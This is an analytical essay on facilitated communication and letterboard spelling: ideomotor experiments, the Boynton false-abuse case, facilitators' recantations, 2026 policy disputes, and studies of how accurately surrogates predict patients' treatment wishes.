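A facilitator can also supply the meaning after the letters are typed. In the 1993 television documentary *Prisoners of Silence*, a mother described what convinced her that her daughter Stacy was communicating. She had been guiding Stacy's hand through D-A-D, which Stacy would not learn. One day, when her father was out, Stacy looked around for him and typed I-M-S-N-O-S. Her mother read this as "I miss nose", because the father greeted Stacy by wiggling his nose. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, a series of articles on a website that opposes the method, describes this as making sense of nonsense. Nobody can now establish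 who chose the letters. But even if Stacy hit them at random, her mother turned them into a sentence and credited Stacy with inventing it.

### The ideomotor effect

The usual explanation for the small movements is the ideomotor effect, in which thinking of a movement or its result leads a person's muscles to produce it without conscious intention. The physiologist William Carpenter coined the term in 1852. For example, someone who holds a weight on a string and expects it to swing tends to make tiny movements that set it swinging, even while trying to keep it still. Ganos, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* that the voluntary motor system produces these movements, although the person doesn't experience them as voluntary.

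People who say "I didn't do it" may be making excuses. Ganos and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. People perceive a key press as starting slightly earlier when they make it themselves than when their finger moves passively. After a hypnotic suggestion that their finger would move by itself, participants pressed the key themselves but judged the timing as if the movement had been passive. Someone pretending would have had no obvious reason to shift those judgments.

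In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998) tested whether ordinary people would do something similar at a keyboard. They taught 40 college students the method with a commercial training video. Each student then facilitated a woman whom the researchers described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but who was really working for them. The researchers had given the students information that she mostly did not have, and 89% of the students produced responses that matched it. All 40 credited her with at least part of the communication, and most with all of it.

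The confederate couldn't have supplied facts she didn't know, so those answers came from the students. The study therefore shows both halves of the error in the same people, after very little training. Students who responded more strongly to a pendulum test also tended to respond more as facilitators, as one would expect if the ideomotor effect caused both. The correlation is weaker evidence for that mechanism than the answers are for authorship, because students eager to please the experimenter might respond more in both tasks. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference to their responses.

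### Answering for a partner who heard no questions

Wegner and colleagues doubted that the ideomotor effect could fully explain facilitators' writing, because ideomotor movements are usually small and brief, whereas facilitators have produced essays and poetry. They proposed that a facilitator moves her hand much as she makes any other voluntary movement, and that her sense of who moved it is a separate judgment that can be wrong.

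The first experiment tested whether people can keep their knowledge out of their answers. Sixty-four Harvard students heard yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them at random. Random answers would be right about half the time, but the students got 82% of the easy questions right ("Does a triangle have 3 sides?") and 54% of the hard ones. Seventeen people waiting for trains at Boston's South Station answered even less randomly, getting 90% of the easy questions right. The students were partly aware of their failure, guessing that they had answered 70% of all the questions correctly when the true figure was 74%.

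In the second experiment, the researchers offered some participants a chance to win $50 for the most random answers. The prize didn't reduce the number of correct answers, but those offered it estimated that they had got 52% right when they had got 64%. The other participants' estimates were close to accurate. Wanting to keep their knowledge out of their answers seems to have convinced people that they had done so.

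Three further experiments added a partner. A student placed two fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, and a confederate rested two fingers on top of them. The experimenter told the student to sense which key the confederate wanted to press, and told the confederate to think of each answer without pressing. Both wore headphones, but the confederate heard only question numbers and prompts to answer, and so had no answers to convey. Afterwards, students estimated how much of the influence over the answers was their own and how much was their partner's.

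| Condition | Easy questions right | Influence credited to the partner (true value 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, after an introduction presenting the method as effective | 87% | 36% |
| Touch, after a film supporting the method | 82% across both film groups | 41% |
| Touch, after a film debunking it | 82% across both film groups | 24% |
| Touch, in the final experiment | 92% | 43% |
| No touch, only "empathizing" with the partner | 94% | 32% |

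Correct answers are weaker evidence here than in the random-answer experiments. The experimenter asked students for their best guess at what the partner wanted to answer, so a student could consciously reason that anyone knows a triangle has three sides. Students who assumed their partner knew the easy answers got more of them right. The researchers tried to weaken this motive by telling some students that the partner heard the questions only subliminally, and accuracy did not fall. But most of those students still thought the partner knew the answers.

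The credit students gave the partner is more telling, although it is also ambiguous, because a student who pictured the partner's answer and then pressed "yes" might reasonably say that the partner had influenced the choice. But that doesn't explain what students reported feeling. Those who had seen the supportive film agreed more strongly that they had felt a pulse from the other person's finger just before they responded (4.8 on a nine-point scale, against 3.6 after the debunking film). They were also less inclined to say that they had controlled the answers. Since Wegner and colleagues assigned the films at random, belief in the method changed what students thought their hands had felt.

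The films had no detectable effect on how many easy questions students got right, and the most accurate students did not credit their partners noticeably more or less than others did in any of the three experiments. This fits the proposal that producing an answer and deciding whose it is are separate processes. It also means that a warning can make a helper more doubtful without making her stop supplying answers. Students who saw the debunking film still credited a quarter of the influence to a partner who had none, though the experimenter had also told them that the method might still work between students.

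### Force passing through a rod

For *The Role of Touch in Facilitated Communication* (1997), Emiko Kezuka measured the physical interaction between the facilitator and the person typing. Her main subjects were a mother and her autistic daughter, J, who had used their own touch-based method for more than six years. With support, J appeared to write letters, poetry and essays. She could press the keys of a word processor by herself but had never produced a message that way. The critical website describes the work in *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*.

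Kezuka set up a "telepathy game" in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. In some trials a rod or ribbon joined J's finger to the mother's hand, and a gauge measured the force passing through it. When the mother could see the card, J's answers were correct. The rod held J's finger back when it started to leave the right key and pulled it back when it overshot. Frame-by-frame video showed J making several quick movements above the keyboard before she pressed a key, apparently feeling for the change in force that signaled when to drop her finger.

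In Kezuka's account, J took an active part in the typing. She had learned to read her mother's pressure, and she would shift her body or pull the machine closer, presumably to feel the pressure better. Kezuka attributed the typing to both unconscious muscle movement and conditioning, in which a helper rewards the right responses until the partner follows ever fainter signals. This explains how a practised pair can type fluently and why J resisted when the form of support changed.

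Kezuka also tested people without disabilities. According to *Controlled Studies*, a group of 32 gave more correct responses with contact than without it, and improved with practice. In a smaller experiment with seven people, touch was enough without any visual cue. Some of those receiving the signals said their hand felt heavy when it passed the right answer. The instruments can establish that force controlled the typing, but not whether J's mother knew she was applying it. The students' reports in the other two laboratories are better evidence about belief.

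### Cues without touch

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. His trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, tended to lean forward after a question and straighten up when the taps reached the right number. Hans only had to stop tapping when he saw von Osten straighten up. Von Osten denied influencing the horse, even after investigators had explained how he was doing it.

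A letterboard helper has more ways to signal than von Osten did. The Transmitter describes how a rapid prompting session with a boy named Aulton produced the word "poetry". Soma Mukhopadhyay, the method's creator, offered him a choice of "'S' for 'science' or 'P' for 'poetry'". He was looking elsewhere, and his finger landed on Q and then on P. She told him that P was right. She moved the board to bring the O closer to his finger, urged him to "keep going", shifted the board again to meet his finger, and kept his hand from moving away before he pressed the R.

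Aulton may have wanted poetry, but the spelling adds almost no evidence that he did, because Mukhopadhyay knew the rest of the word as soon as she accepted the P. She also passed over the Q, and a helper who chooses which taps count and when a word is finished can produce a readable answer from very loose pointing. Kezuka noticed other visual signals in the laboratory, such as a sender's eyes settling near the right answer.

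In a classroom study by Kerrin, Murdock and colleagues, *Who's Doing the Pointing?* (1998), a speech-language pathologist with about 16 years of experience worked with two autistic students during ordinary lessons. She began wearing sunglasses the week before the test so that the students would get used to them, and in the blind condition she slipped cardboard behind the lenses. *Analysis of "Who's Doing the Pointing"* reports that the students did not seem to notice. According to the online annotated bibliography *Ideomotor Response*, they answered more accurately when she could see, although she did not think she was influencing them.

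She was physically holding the students back as they pointed, so the result is not evidence that helpers can cue without touch. The cardboard also hid the letters from her, and a supporter could argue that nobody can steady a hand well with their eyes covered. The Finnish tests are stronger on this point because the facilitators could see the keyboard. Still, sunglasses would be a cheap way to start testing letterboard helpers, who don't hold anyone's hand and would lose only their view of the material and the board.

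The research on touch also bears on the eye-tracking dispute. Jaswal and colleagues argue that each cue from an assistant would have to single out one letter from 26, but Hans and J needed much less. If a finger is already moving across the letters, a single signal to stop is enough, because the finger's position determines the letter. Their stronger argument is about speed, since a finger that moves on every second has little time to search. A user could save time by guessing the next letter from the ones already spelled, but that would require knowing how to spell.

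### From student volunteers to practising facilitators

The students in these experiments were not practising facilitators. They had known their partners for minutes and had little at stake, and Wegner's volunteers pressed only "yes" or "no". An experienced facilitator could in principle have learned to feel a real intention in a partner's hand. The experiments show that unintentionally influencing a partner's answers and mistakenly crediting the partner with them is enough to produce messages of this kind, but not that this happened in a particular classroom.

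The blind tests fill that gap. They involved working pairs, and the typed words followed what the facilitator knew, which identifies the facilitator as the author in real cases. The student experiments are still needed to explain how a sincere person could fail to notice.

Practice probably makes the error worse. Janyce Boynton, a former facilitator, told The Daily Orange in *How facilitators control words typed in facilitated communication without realizing* that with so much else to attend to, "you lose sight of what's happening with your hand". The more she practised, the more fluid the movements felt, which made the method seem to work. Working facilitators also watch the words appear, which Wegner's students did not. Wegner and colleagues suspect that this would strengthen belief and increase misplaced credit further.

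Using force is also part of the method. *Probing Facilitated Communication Beyond the State of the Art* (Pavon, 2023), a doctoral thesis sympathetic to the method, describes a "return gesture" after each key, in which the facilitator often pulls the partner's hand back towards the chest or resists its movement towards the keyboard. In 1993 the behaviour analyst Genae Hall listed a facilitator's other jobs, including positioning the arm, keeping up a rhythm and pulling back from "obvious errors" (recounted in *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*). To pull back from errors, a facilitator has to decide which letters are wrong, and that is a way of choosing letters. Some facilitators also admit to typing the first letters of a word to get a partner started, or finishing a word once they have the gist. Long messages are much easier to explain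 if they grow out of many small acts of help, some of them deliberate, that the facilitator doesn't count as writing.

Pavon objects to all-or-nothing explanations. She proposes that pairs range from independent typing to typing in which the facilitator's influence and expectations play a part. The laboratory studies don't rule out a mixture, and J did contribute, in a sense, by skillfully following pressure. But a reader who relies on a message needs to know who chose its content, because a jointly produced message can express the facilitator's wishes under the partner's name.

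### Confidence, sincerity and surprise

A proxy's confidence is poor evidence that the words came from the represented person. The films shifted the influence Wegner's students credited to their partners by 17 percentage points, though the partners never had any. Sincerity is no better as evidence, because a proxy who honestly reports what she believes may have no special access to where the words came from. Even a strong wish not to interfere can mislead her, as it did the people hoping to win $50.

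Surprising content is more persuasive, because people expect to recognise their own ideas. Pavon describes supporting someone who typed details of an unlikely event that Pavon believed she could not have known about herself. She calls the experience pivotal, and it led her to research the method. An anecdote like this is a good reason to run a controlled test, but it can't replace one, since people forget what they have overheard and guess better than they realise. Hall suggested that facilitators may also be surprised by their own words because they are too busy to edit their thoughts as they normally would, and so conclude that someone else wrote them.

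Two people can also produce a message that neither of them planned. In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) tracked the eye movements of Ouija enthusiasts at a paranormal conference. Players were worse at looking ahead to the next letter during a session than when they deliberately spelled out words. The players improved as each answer unfolded, and the researchers could account for meaningful answers only by considering both players together. The researchers suggest that the first letters are close to random and that the pair then impose increasing structure on the answer. Both players could therefore be surprised by an answer they produced themselves.

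Only the facilitator's mistake about authorship could carry over to an AI rater who chooses between two replies for a 14-year-old girl. The ideomotor effect doesn't apply, because the rater doesn't support anyone's hand or give anyone cues. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* distinguishes the background feeling of controlling an action from the explicit judgment of who caused it, which draws on beliefs and context. The rater knows that she clicked on B, but she could still be wrong about whether the preference behind the click was the girl's or her own.

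There is little direct evidence for that kind of mistake because, as *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* points out, research on the sense of agency has mostly dealt with bodily actions and their effects. The closest case here is Wegner's no-touch condition, in which 39 students credited about a third of the influence to a person they were only trying to empathize with. But that person was in the same room, and the students had heard the experimenter tell them to form an answer to every question. A rater usually has no such person beside her, and she may know that she is guessing from her own tastes.

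## Retractions by facilitators and the method's survival

Very few facilitators have publicly withdrawn the claim that their partners wrote the messages. The best-documented exception is Janyce Boynton, a former speech therapist in Maine, who learned during a child abuse investigation that she had been writing the messages herself.

### The Boynton case

In the early 1990s, Boynton worked with Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic student who did not speak. A school technician who was already typing with Betsy introduced Boynton to facilitated communication. According to Vyse's 2018 profile, *An Artist with a Science-Based Mission*, Boynton wondered at first whether she was influencing the words, and took a two-day course to address the doubt. She came back more confident. She told The Daily Orange that the course was mostly lectures, and that trainees practised on one another before the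 instructor certified them.

In 1992, Betsy began to hit and scratch, and once struck Boynton hard in the face. Within days, during a session in Boynton's office, the pair typed messages suggesting that someone had sexually abused Betsy. Boynton reported this, and a police officer and a state counsellor interviewed Betsy with Boynton facilitating. The answers became graphic when the counsellor asked more specific questions. The messages accused Betsy's father and brother, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). In other accounts, they also accused her mother. The authorities removed Betsy and her brother from their parents' home.

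The interview was unlikely to expose the error, because Boynton could answer every question from her own suspicions. Phil Worden, the lawyer who acted as the children's guardian, brought in Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to find out who was typing. Shane showed Betsy and Boynton each a picture of a familiar object, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones. When the pictures differed, the pair typed the name of what Boynton had seen. Shane also asked about things that Betsy would know and Boynton would not, such as the colour of the family's car. They got none of these right. Worden, who was watching, recalled his reaction in the 1993 Frontline documentary *Prisoners of Silence*: "God, it's really true. This stuff is bogus."

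Betsy and her brother went home. Boynton had started to doubt the method during the test, and she gave it up once she saw the results. She then persuaded the school administration to ban it throughout the system as a precaution, although the administration took no position on whether it worked. She later apologised to Betsy's parents on national television, with everyone's consent, and they accepted. In 1995 she wrote about the experience for a parents' magazine. Her fullest account, *Facilitated communication—what harm it can do*, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2012, after Shane suggested she write for a special issue.

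Shane's test showed that the facilitator had written the accusation, so the messages could no longer be treated as evidence of anything Betsy knew. The test could not determine whether anyone had ever harmed her, and abuse of disabled children is common enough that a teacher should take signs of it seriously.

### Why her precautions failed

Boynton had tried to be careful. *Facilitated Communication Persists Despite Scientific Criticism* (Novella, 2012) quotes her article's list of the checks she and her colleagues took from published guidelines. They compared the typed answers with the student's behavior, and looked for spelling and grammar mistakes and turns of phrase that might reflect her own outlook. They tried to put as little pressure as possible on her arm, and believed they were vigilant enough to notice any influence of their own.

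A facilitator's own words could pass all of these checks. Boynton could see how Betsy behaved, so anything Boynton unknowingly wrote would tend to fit that behaviour, and a story of abuse fitted the hitting and scratching very well. Misspellings appear whenever a finger lands on the wrong key, whether the student or the facilitator is aiming it. A therapist who knows a student has some idea of how that student might phrase things. Kezuka's measurements showed how a practised partner can follow changes in pressure. A facilitator who watches for her own influence is relying on the same sense of control that has already misled her. Novella concludes that the checks gave a false sense of security and deepened the self-deception. None of them required Betsy to report something Boynton didn't know, as a question about the family car would have.

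Boynton also didn't hear from anyone who might have suggested such a question. When she had doubts, she consulted advocates of the method and read their literature. In *The Consequences of “Circling the Wagons”*, she recalls workshop leaders advising her to disregard negative reports. She later learned that these reports included press coverage of the "Carla" case in Australia, which involved the method's founder, Rosemary Crossley, and was one of the first false accusations of abuse made through the method.

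Boynton does not remember suspecting abuse before the words appeared. In hindsight, she thinks she supplied an explanation for Betsy's violence, since school staff who see a sudden change in a student often wonder about trouble at home. Workshop leaders in her training had also encouraged the idea by telling facilitators that their partners trusted them for help in speaking out, and Boynton came to feel that she was the only person Betsy trusted. She reacted to each message as though Betsy had confided in her, which made the next message more alarming.

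Boynton now believes that Betsy was more likely hitting her because Betsy disliked having her hand held. This is plausible, and some of the Finnish pupils resisted in similar ways. But it is Boynton's second interpretation of the same behaviour, and Betsy has confirmed neither.

### Other facilitators who recanted

Before their own tests, staff at the O.D. Heck center had gone further with the method than Boynton. Marian Pitsas, a speech pathologist there, told Frontline that three staff members went for training and then quickly trained all the autism programme's staff, across all three shifts. The programme's director thought they were about to redefine autism. After the tests, several staff members said on camera that they had been wrong.

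Pitsas also described how she had kept believing in the method after hearing about Australian studies that found facilitator influence. She told herself that the Australians held their letterboards in the air, while her own team kept theirs on the table. "Well, I was dead wrong," she said, in a passage Boynton quotes in *Response to Reader Question* (2024).

Steven Li, a volunteer who became curious about letterboard spelling through *The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast which claims that some non-speaking autistic people can read minds, recanted much more recently. In *Warnings From a Former Believer*, Li describes holding a wireless keyboard in the air for a person who had been spelling for six years. If the answer was "hat" and the finger stalled over G, he moved the keyboard to put H in front of it. If the finger touched a key too lightly, he pressed the keyboard into the finger. He thought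 he was helping with apraxia, a difficulty in planning movements, and did not see how this could influence the answer. Within half an hour, the pair could easily answer any question in the lesson.

By the third session, he had noticed that the speller made mistakes or stopped whenever he looked away, held the keyboard still or stopped thinking about the words. He suspected that he could make the speller type anything he liked, but he never tried because it felt unethical. About every 15 minutes, the speller would take a nearby laptop and, without help, type the title of a particular cartoon episode into YouTube and find a favourite scene. The explanation in a guidebook for spellers was that people could manage familiar phrases alone but needed coaching for real conversation.

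In the fourth session, the keyboard produced "FINALLY A REAL FRIEND". Another speller, who did not know this one, had greeted Li with the same words a month earlier. Li began researching the method to prove the sceptics wrong, watched *Prisoners of Silence*, and concluded that he had been writing the messages himself.

Li's account is weaker evidence of authorship than Boynton's because he describes no blind test. Looking away might have disrupted a real speller who needed the keyboard held steady, and the repeated phrase could be a common greeting among people who spell. But unlike Boynton, who did not know that she was moving Betsy's hand, Li knew that he was moving the keyboard and which letter he was moving it towards, and he classed this as support.

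Such accounts are rare. Li's was published on facilitatedcommunication.org, a website run by critics of the method. *Interviews with former facilitators*, a page on the site, names the O.D. Heck staff as the pioneers and Boynton as one of the few to speak publicly since. The critics thank Li there and hope that others will follow. The site publishes stories only with permission, so there may be more that the public has not heard. Speaking out can also be difficult. Boynton's superintendent pressed her not to talk to reporters, and she told The Daily Orange that she still found it emotional to know she had hurt people.

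People have changed their minds in the other direction as well. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, Prizant (2026), a speech-language pathologist who first encountered facilitated communication in 1991, describes how he came to reconsider the authenticity of assisted communication. A change of mind in either direction proves little by itself, so the evidence behind it is what matters. Boynton changed hers after seeing that she had been answering questions about pictures Betsy never saw.

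### Withdrawn accusations, programmes and papers

When a facilitator recants, she withdraws her own testimony about who was typing. Betsy had never made an accusation herself.

Police and courts may also drop an accusation without anyone recanting. In February 2015, police told a man on Prince Edward Island, Canada, when he arrived at his daughter's group home, that he was accused of sexually assaulting her. Staff had obtained the accusation through facilitated communication, and for six months neither he nor his wife could see her. The case appears in *False Allegations of Abuse*, a collection on the critics' website, along with newspaper reports of British families separated by similar claims. A collection like this cannot show how often such accusations occur. A dropped case is also weaker evidence about authorship than a failed blind test, because prosecutors may have dropped it for lack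 of corroboration.

ASHA lists false allegations of sexual abuse among the harms of the method. KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism*, published in June 2026, reports that the accusations have sometimes targeted fathers or other people who were sceptical of the spelling. This would make sense if facilitators wrote the accusations, since they have a reason to distrust sceptics.

Some institutions have also withdrawn support. In 2018, the University of Northern Iowa hosted a summer institute that taught facilitated communication, and offered college credit for some of its workshops. Boynton and her allies drafted a letter of protest that 30 academics and professionals signed. The provost appointed a committee, and in October announced that the university would stop hosting the summer institute. But Syracuse University kept its own institute. According to Boynton's *Has FC changed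 since the early 1990s?*, Christine Ashby, another supporter of the method, took over there when Douglas Biklen retired.

No journal appears to have formally retracted a paper in favour of facilitated communication. Critics have instead published replies, which leave the original papers in the literature. One is a one-page letter in *Autism Research* by Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026), *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*. The absence of retractions is weak evidence for the method, since journals usually retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and a researcher can accurately report an interview typed through a facilitator while being wrong about who gave the answers. In 2018 a mother stopped the publication of a message-passing study, but this was not a retraction because the journal had not yet published it.

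### Why the tests did not end the practice

Supporters teach belief in the user as part of the technique. Boynton has called facilitated communication "a belief system" (quoted in Slate, 2015). Its central principle is to "presume competence", which means assuming that a person who does not speak can still understand and think. Biklen told Frontline that he had always considered this "the humane thing to do", even when people showed no outward sign of competence. It is a sensible rule for how to treat people, because a teacher who wrongly assumes that a pupil can't understand may never teach the pupil anything, while the opposite mistake may only waste some lessons. However, the principle doesn't help determine who typed a particular sentence.

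Li writes that parents are told to ignore a child's "apraxic body" and carry on when the child cries, runs away or throws the board. Once resistance counts as a symptom, the child has few ways left to refuse. Biklen relied on users' messages to defend the method. When Frontline asked why autistic people should need someone to hold their hands, he quoted a person who had told him that it helped by slowing them down. If that answer came through a facilitator, it may have been the facilitator's own theory.

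Negative results had little effect on this belief. "It almost doesn't matter how many instances of failed studies we have," Biklen said in the documentary. This view is partly defensible, because one well-controlled success would show that some people can communicate this way, however many others had failed. But it would not show that anyone else's messages were their own. Boynton complains that promoters also blamed failures on poorly trained facilitators, which protects the method from almost any result. According to KFF Health News, the host of the podcast *The Telepathy Tapes* showed a speller and a facilitator two different things, and the speller typed what the facilitator had seen. Shane had obtained the same result with Boynton and Betsy, but the podcast presented it as telepathy.

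Many supporters regard testing as an insult. Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old who types on a keyboard that her mother holds, told KFF Health News that calls for such tests show a lack of respect for disabled people. Elizabeth Vosseller, who founded Spelling to Communicate, points out that hearing people long dismissed deaf people as cognitively impaired. She and Soma Mukhopadhyay, the creator of the Rapid Prompting Method, both decline blind testing, and practitioners argue that it puts severely disabled people under stress to satisfy sceptics. That history is a good reason to let users and their families help design the tests, but the tests are still needed because both women acknowledge that the person holding the board can steer the answers. Mukhopadhyay says she often sees parents do so out of enthusiasm. She does not challenge them because she thinks it would be wrong to come between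 parent and child, which leaves nobody in the room to point out the steering.

Families also have a lot to lose by doubting the method. Ally Betchan, a 22-year-old Texan who does not speak, travels with her family every month to see Mukhopadhyay, at $110 for 45 minutes. They know about the controversy, but her aunt said, "We don't need data to know that it's real." Amy Lutz, a historian of medicine and a critic of the method whose own son speaks very little, thinks that belief in a brilliant hidden mind can make a lifetime of exhausting care seem worthwhile. She is describing other people's motives, but a parent who came to doubt the spelling would lose every conversation, and perhaps the person they thought they had come to know. Tracy Simmons, who holds the letterboard for her 17-year-old son Noah, is less certain than Betchan's family and accepts that whoever holds it could be steering.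 She continues because she hopes he will learn to type by himself, which he can already do for short periods.

Practitioners say that the newer methods are unrelated to facilitated communication because the helper does not touch the speller. Vosseller's method alone has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries. The difference matters to the evidence because no adequate blind test of letterboards has yet been published. The absence of touch is less reassuring as a safeguard. Letterboard helpers now hold their boards in the air, and Pitsas had thought her own team was safe precisely because they did not do this.

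Supporters' best evidence is the small number of people who now write without a helper. Mukhopadhyay's son Tito published a book at 11 and went on to write and type on his own. She estimates that about 15 of the thousands of people she has trained have also learned to write on their own. Vikram Jaswal, the psychologist behind the eye-tracking study, says that a handful of the couple of hundred spellers he has met can type independently. These people show that observers can badly underestimate someone who does not speak. Helen Tager-Flusberg, an autism researcher who respects Shane's work from the 1990s, told The Transmitter that it is "anti-science" to deny that anyone at all can communicate independently. But by these figures, the great majority of spellers still depend on a helper, and the few who write independently do not show that the others' words are their own.

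In *Why Wouldn't You Try It?*, a post on the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's blog, Strauss (2026) argues that the danger lies in not believing in spelling. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, wants researchers to weigh the risk of influence against the risk of underestimating people who understand. Both risks are serious, and a good blind test would reduce them. Woolgar is running such tests and separately recording brain activity to look for signs that non-speaking people understand speech.

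### Assisted spelling in 2026

By 2018, at least 19 professional, governmental and advocacy groups had issued statements against facilitated communication, according to a count cited by Vyse. Assisted spelling nevertheless features in federal policy discussions. Bonker, one of the two spellers whom Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed to the federal autism panel, supplied language for its April resolution on "robust" communication programmes. She also wants the health department to pay for training in assisted spelling, and met a senior Kennedy aide the day before the session. The resolution does not commit the government to any funding, but the panel's task is to set priorities for federal research and policy.

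A month earlier, mainstream autism experts and advocates had formed a rival body, the Independent Autism Coordinating Committee, where Lutz objected to spending "a single penny" on spelling. KFF Health News found that many parents in Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement see the dispute much as they see the one over vaccines, believing that the medical establishment is rejecting something that helps their children. The alliance may explain some of the method's political success, but it is not evidence of who chooses the letters.

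In New York, campaigners want a Communication Bill of Rights that would guarantee the right to use assisted spelling. State senator Patricia Fahy added wording to a disability rights bill that would limit payments to "verified" methods that assure the patient's autonomy, and in March anti-vaccine activists who advocate for spellers attacked her for it. The public also encountered spelling through *Upward Bound*, a bestselling novel by Woody Brown, who communicates on a letterboard that his mother holds. When the two appeared on the *Today* show in April, she spoke in full sentences that she attributed to him, but KFF Health News reported that they did not match the letters viewers could see him choose. The clip was not a controlled test and cannot establish how the book was written.

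Critics presented a review of the spelling methods at ASHA's annual convention in 2025. According to *ASHA 2025*, the critics' own account, a group of researchers complained to the association of "scientific mis-steps" in the session. They said that they were running rigorous trials of authorship, that their early results were "compelling and informative", and that they hoped to present them at the 2026 convention. Before that convention, which ended on November 21, others accused ASHA of giving a role to four anti-FC activists whose credentials they considered deficient, according to *Dispatch from this year’s American Speech-Language-Hearing Association Convention in Indianapolis*, on the same website. Independent outlets do not seem to have covered the quarrel. The trials matter much more than anyone's credentials because they could provide the evidence that both camps say is missing.

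### What recantations are evidence of

To the former facilitators Boynton and Li, substitution felt like easy conversation with someone who trusted them. Both noticed signs of their own influence but had decent motives for not pursuing them. Boynton went to the method's teachers because she wanted to learn it properly. Li, who did not want to manipulate a disabled person, never tried to find out whether he could.

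The facilitators may not remember all this accurately. Boynton published her full account about twenty years after the events, when she had read the research on how facilitators fool themselves, and Li wrote his after finding an explanation in a documentary. People who have accepted that they wrote the messages themselves may remember more early doubt than they felt.

Recantations can't show how common substitution is. Facilitators recant publicly only if they encounter contrary evidence, accept it, and are willing to admit a painful mistake. Nobody knows how many others quietly stopped, or how many carried on because they never took a test. The small number of recantations is therefore not evidence that the method works, and a larger number would not replace blind tests of facilitators and the people they work with.

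Boynton's memory of her own test helps explain how she arrived at her answers, which the scores could not show. When Shane asked a question she didn't know the answer to, she found herself searching for one that Betsy might give. She was still trying to speak for Betsy, but could rely only on her own idea of what Betsy would say.

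## Predicting another person's wishes from one's own

When relatives tell a doctor what an unconscious patient would have wanted, everyone involved knows they are guessing, whereas Boynton had guessed at another person's answers without realising it. Relatives' guesses are easier to study than facilitated typing, because researchers can ask people who can still speak for themselves what treatment they would want, and separately ask their relatives to guess.

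### The substituted judgment standard

Doctors usually call a proxy for such a patient a surrogate. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the sequence of steps on which the law in many western countries is based. If the patient left an advance directive, a document stating what care they want, doctors should follow it. If not, the surrogate applies the substituted judgment standard, making the decision the patient would have made. The surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests only when nobody knows much about the patient's wishes. At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

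Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, give the example of a surrogate who must decide whether a comatose patient should start dialysis. The surrogate must work out what this patient would have said in these circumstances. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, list four things the standard rules out: what surrogates would want for themselves, what they want for their loved one, what they think is best for the patient, and what they think most people would want. The first two are both the surrogate's own preferences, but they can differ. A man who would refuse a ventilator for himself may still want his wife to have one because he can't bear to lose her.

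### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. In one scenario, a stroke patient was in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

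That figure measures agreement between surrogates' predictions and what people said they would want if they were ill. Researchers can't check predictions against the wishes of someone who is already unconscious. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse when making actual decisions, since they must absorb medical facts while grieving.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that surrogates can tell what a particular patient wants when nearly all patients want the same treatment. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who said yes for everybody would have scored 97.5%. Surrogates identified one of the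 five patients who would have refused it.

Researchers often correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than expected from how often each side says yes. Kappa was only 0.18 in the tPA scenario and −0.02 when surrogates were asked whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial. These values show that the surrogates knew little about how the patients differed from one another, but they don't show whether the surrogates were reporting their own wishes.

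### Separating the two preferences

A simple model makes the question more precise. Suppose a surrogate predicts a patient's answers to many treatment questions, with 1 for accepting treatment and 0 for refusing it. Then

p = a + βt + λo + error,

where p is the prediction, t is the patient's (the represented person's) true preference and o is the surrogate's own. The constant a captures a general lean towards predicting yes or no. Sensitivity, β, is how far the prediction moves when the patient's preference changes and the surrogate's stays the same. The projection weight, λ, is how far it moves when the surrogate's preference changes and the patient's stays the same. An ideal surrogate has β = 1 and λ = 0. One who simply reports her own view has β = 0 and λ = 1. A surrogate who says yes for everybody has zero for both, and would have beaten the real surrogates in the tPA scenario.

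Suppose a father and daughter each answer 100 treatment questions and agree on 70. If the daughter predicts her father's answers by giving her own, she scores 70%, slightly above the average in the 2006 review, without using any knowledge of him. Other daughters could get the same score in very different ways.

| How the daughter predicts | Right on the 70 agreements | Right on the 30 disagreements | Total right | β | λ |
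|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only her own view | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Relies mostly on her own view but knows a little about his | 60 | 10 | 70 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Ignores her own view and remembers his imperfectly | 49 | 21 | 70 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Knows his view perfectly | 70 | 30 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the two middle ones. Let A be the share she gets right where they agree and D the share she gets right where they disagree. If yes and no are about equally common in both sets, then β = A + D − 1 and λ = A − D.

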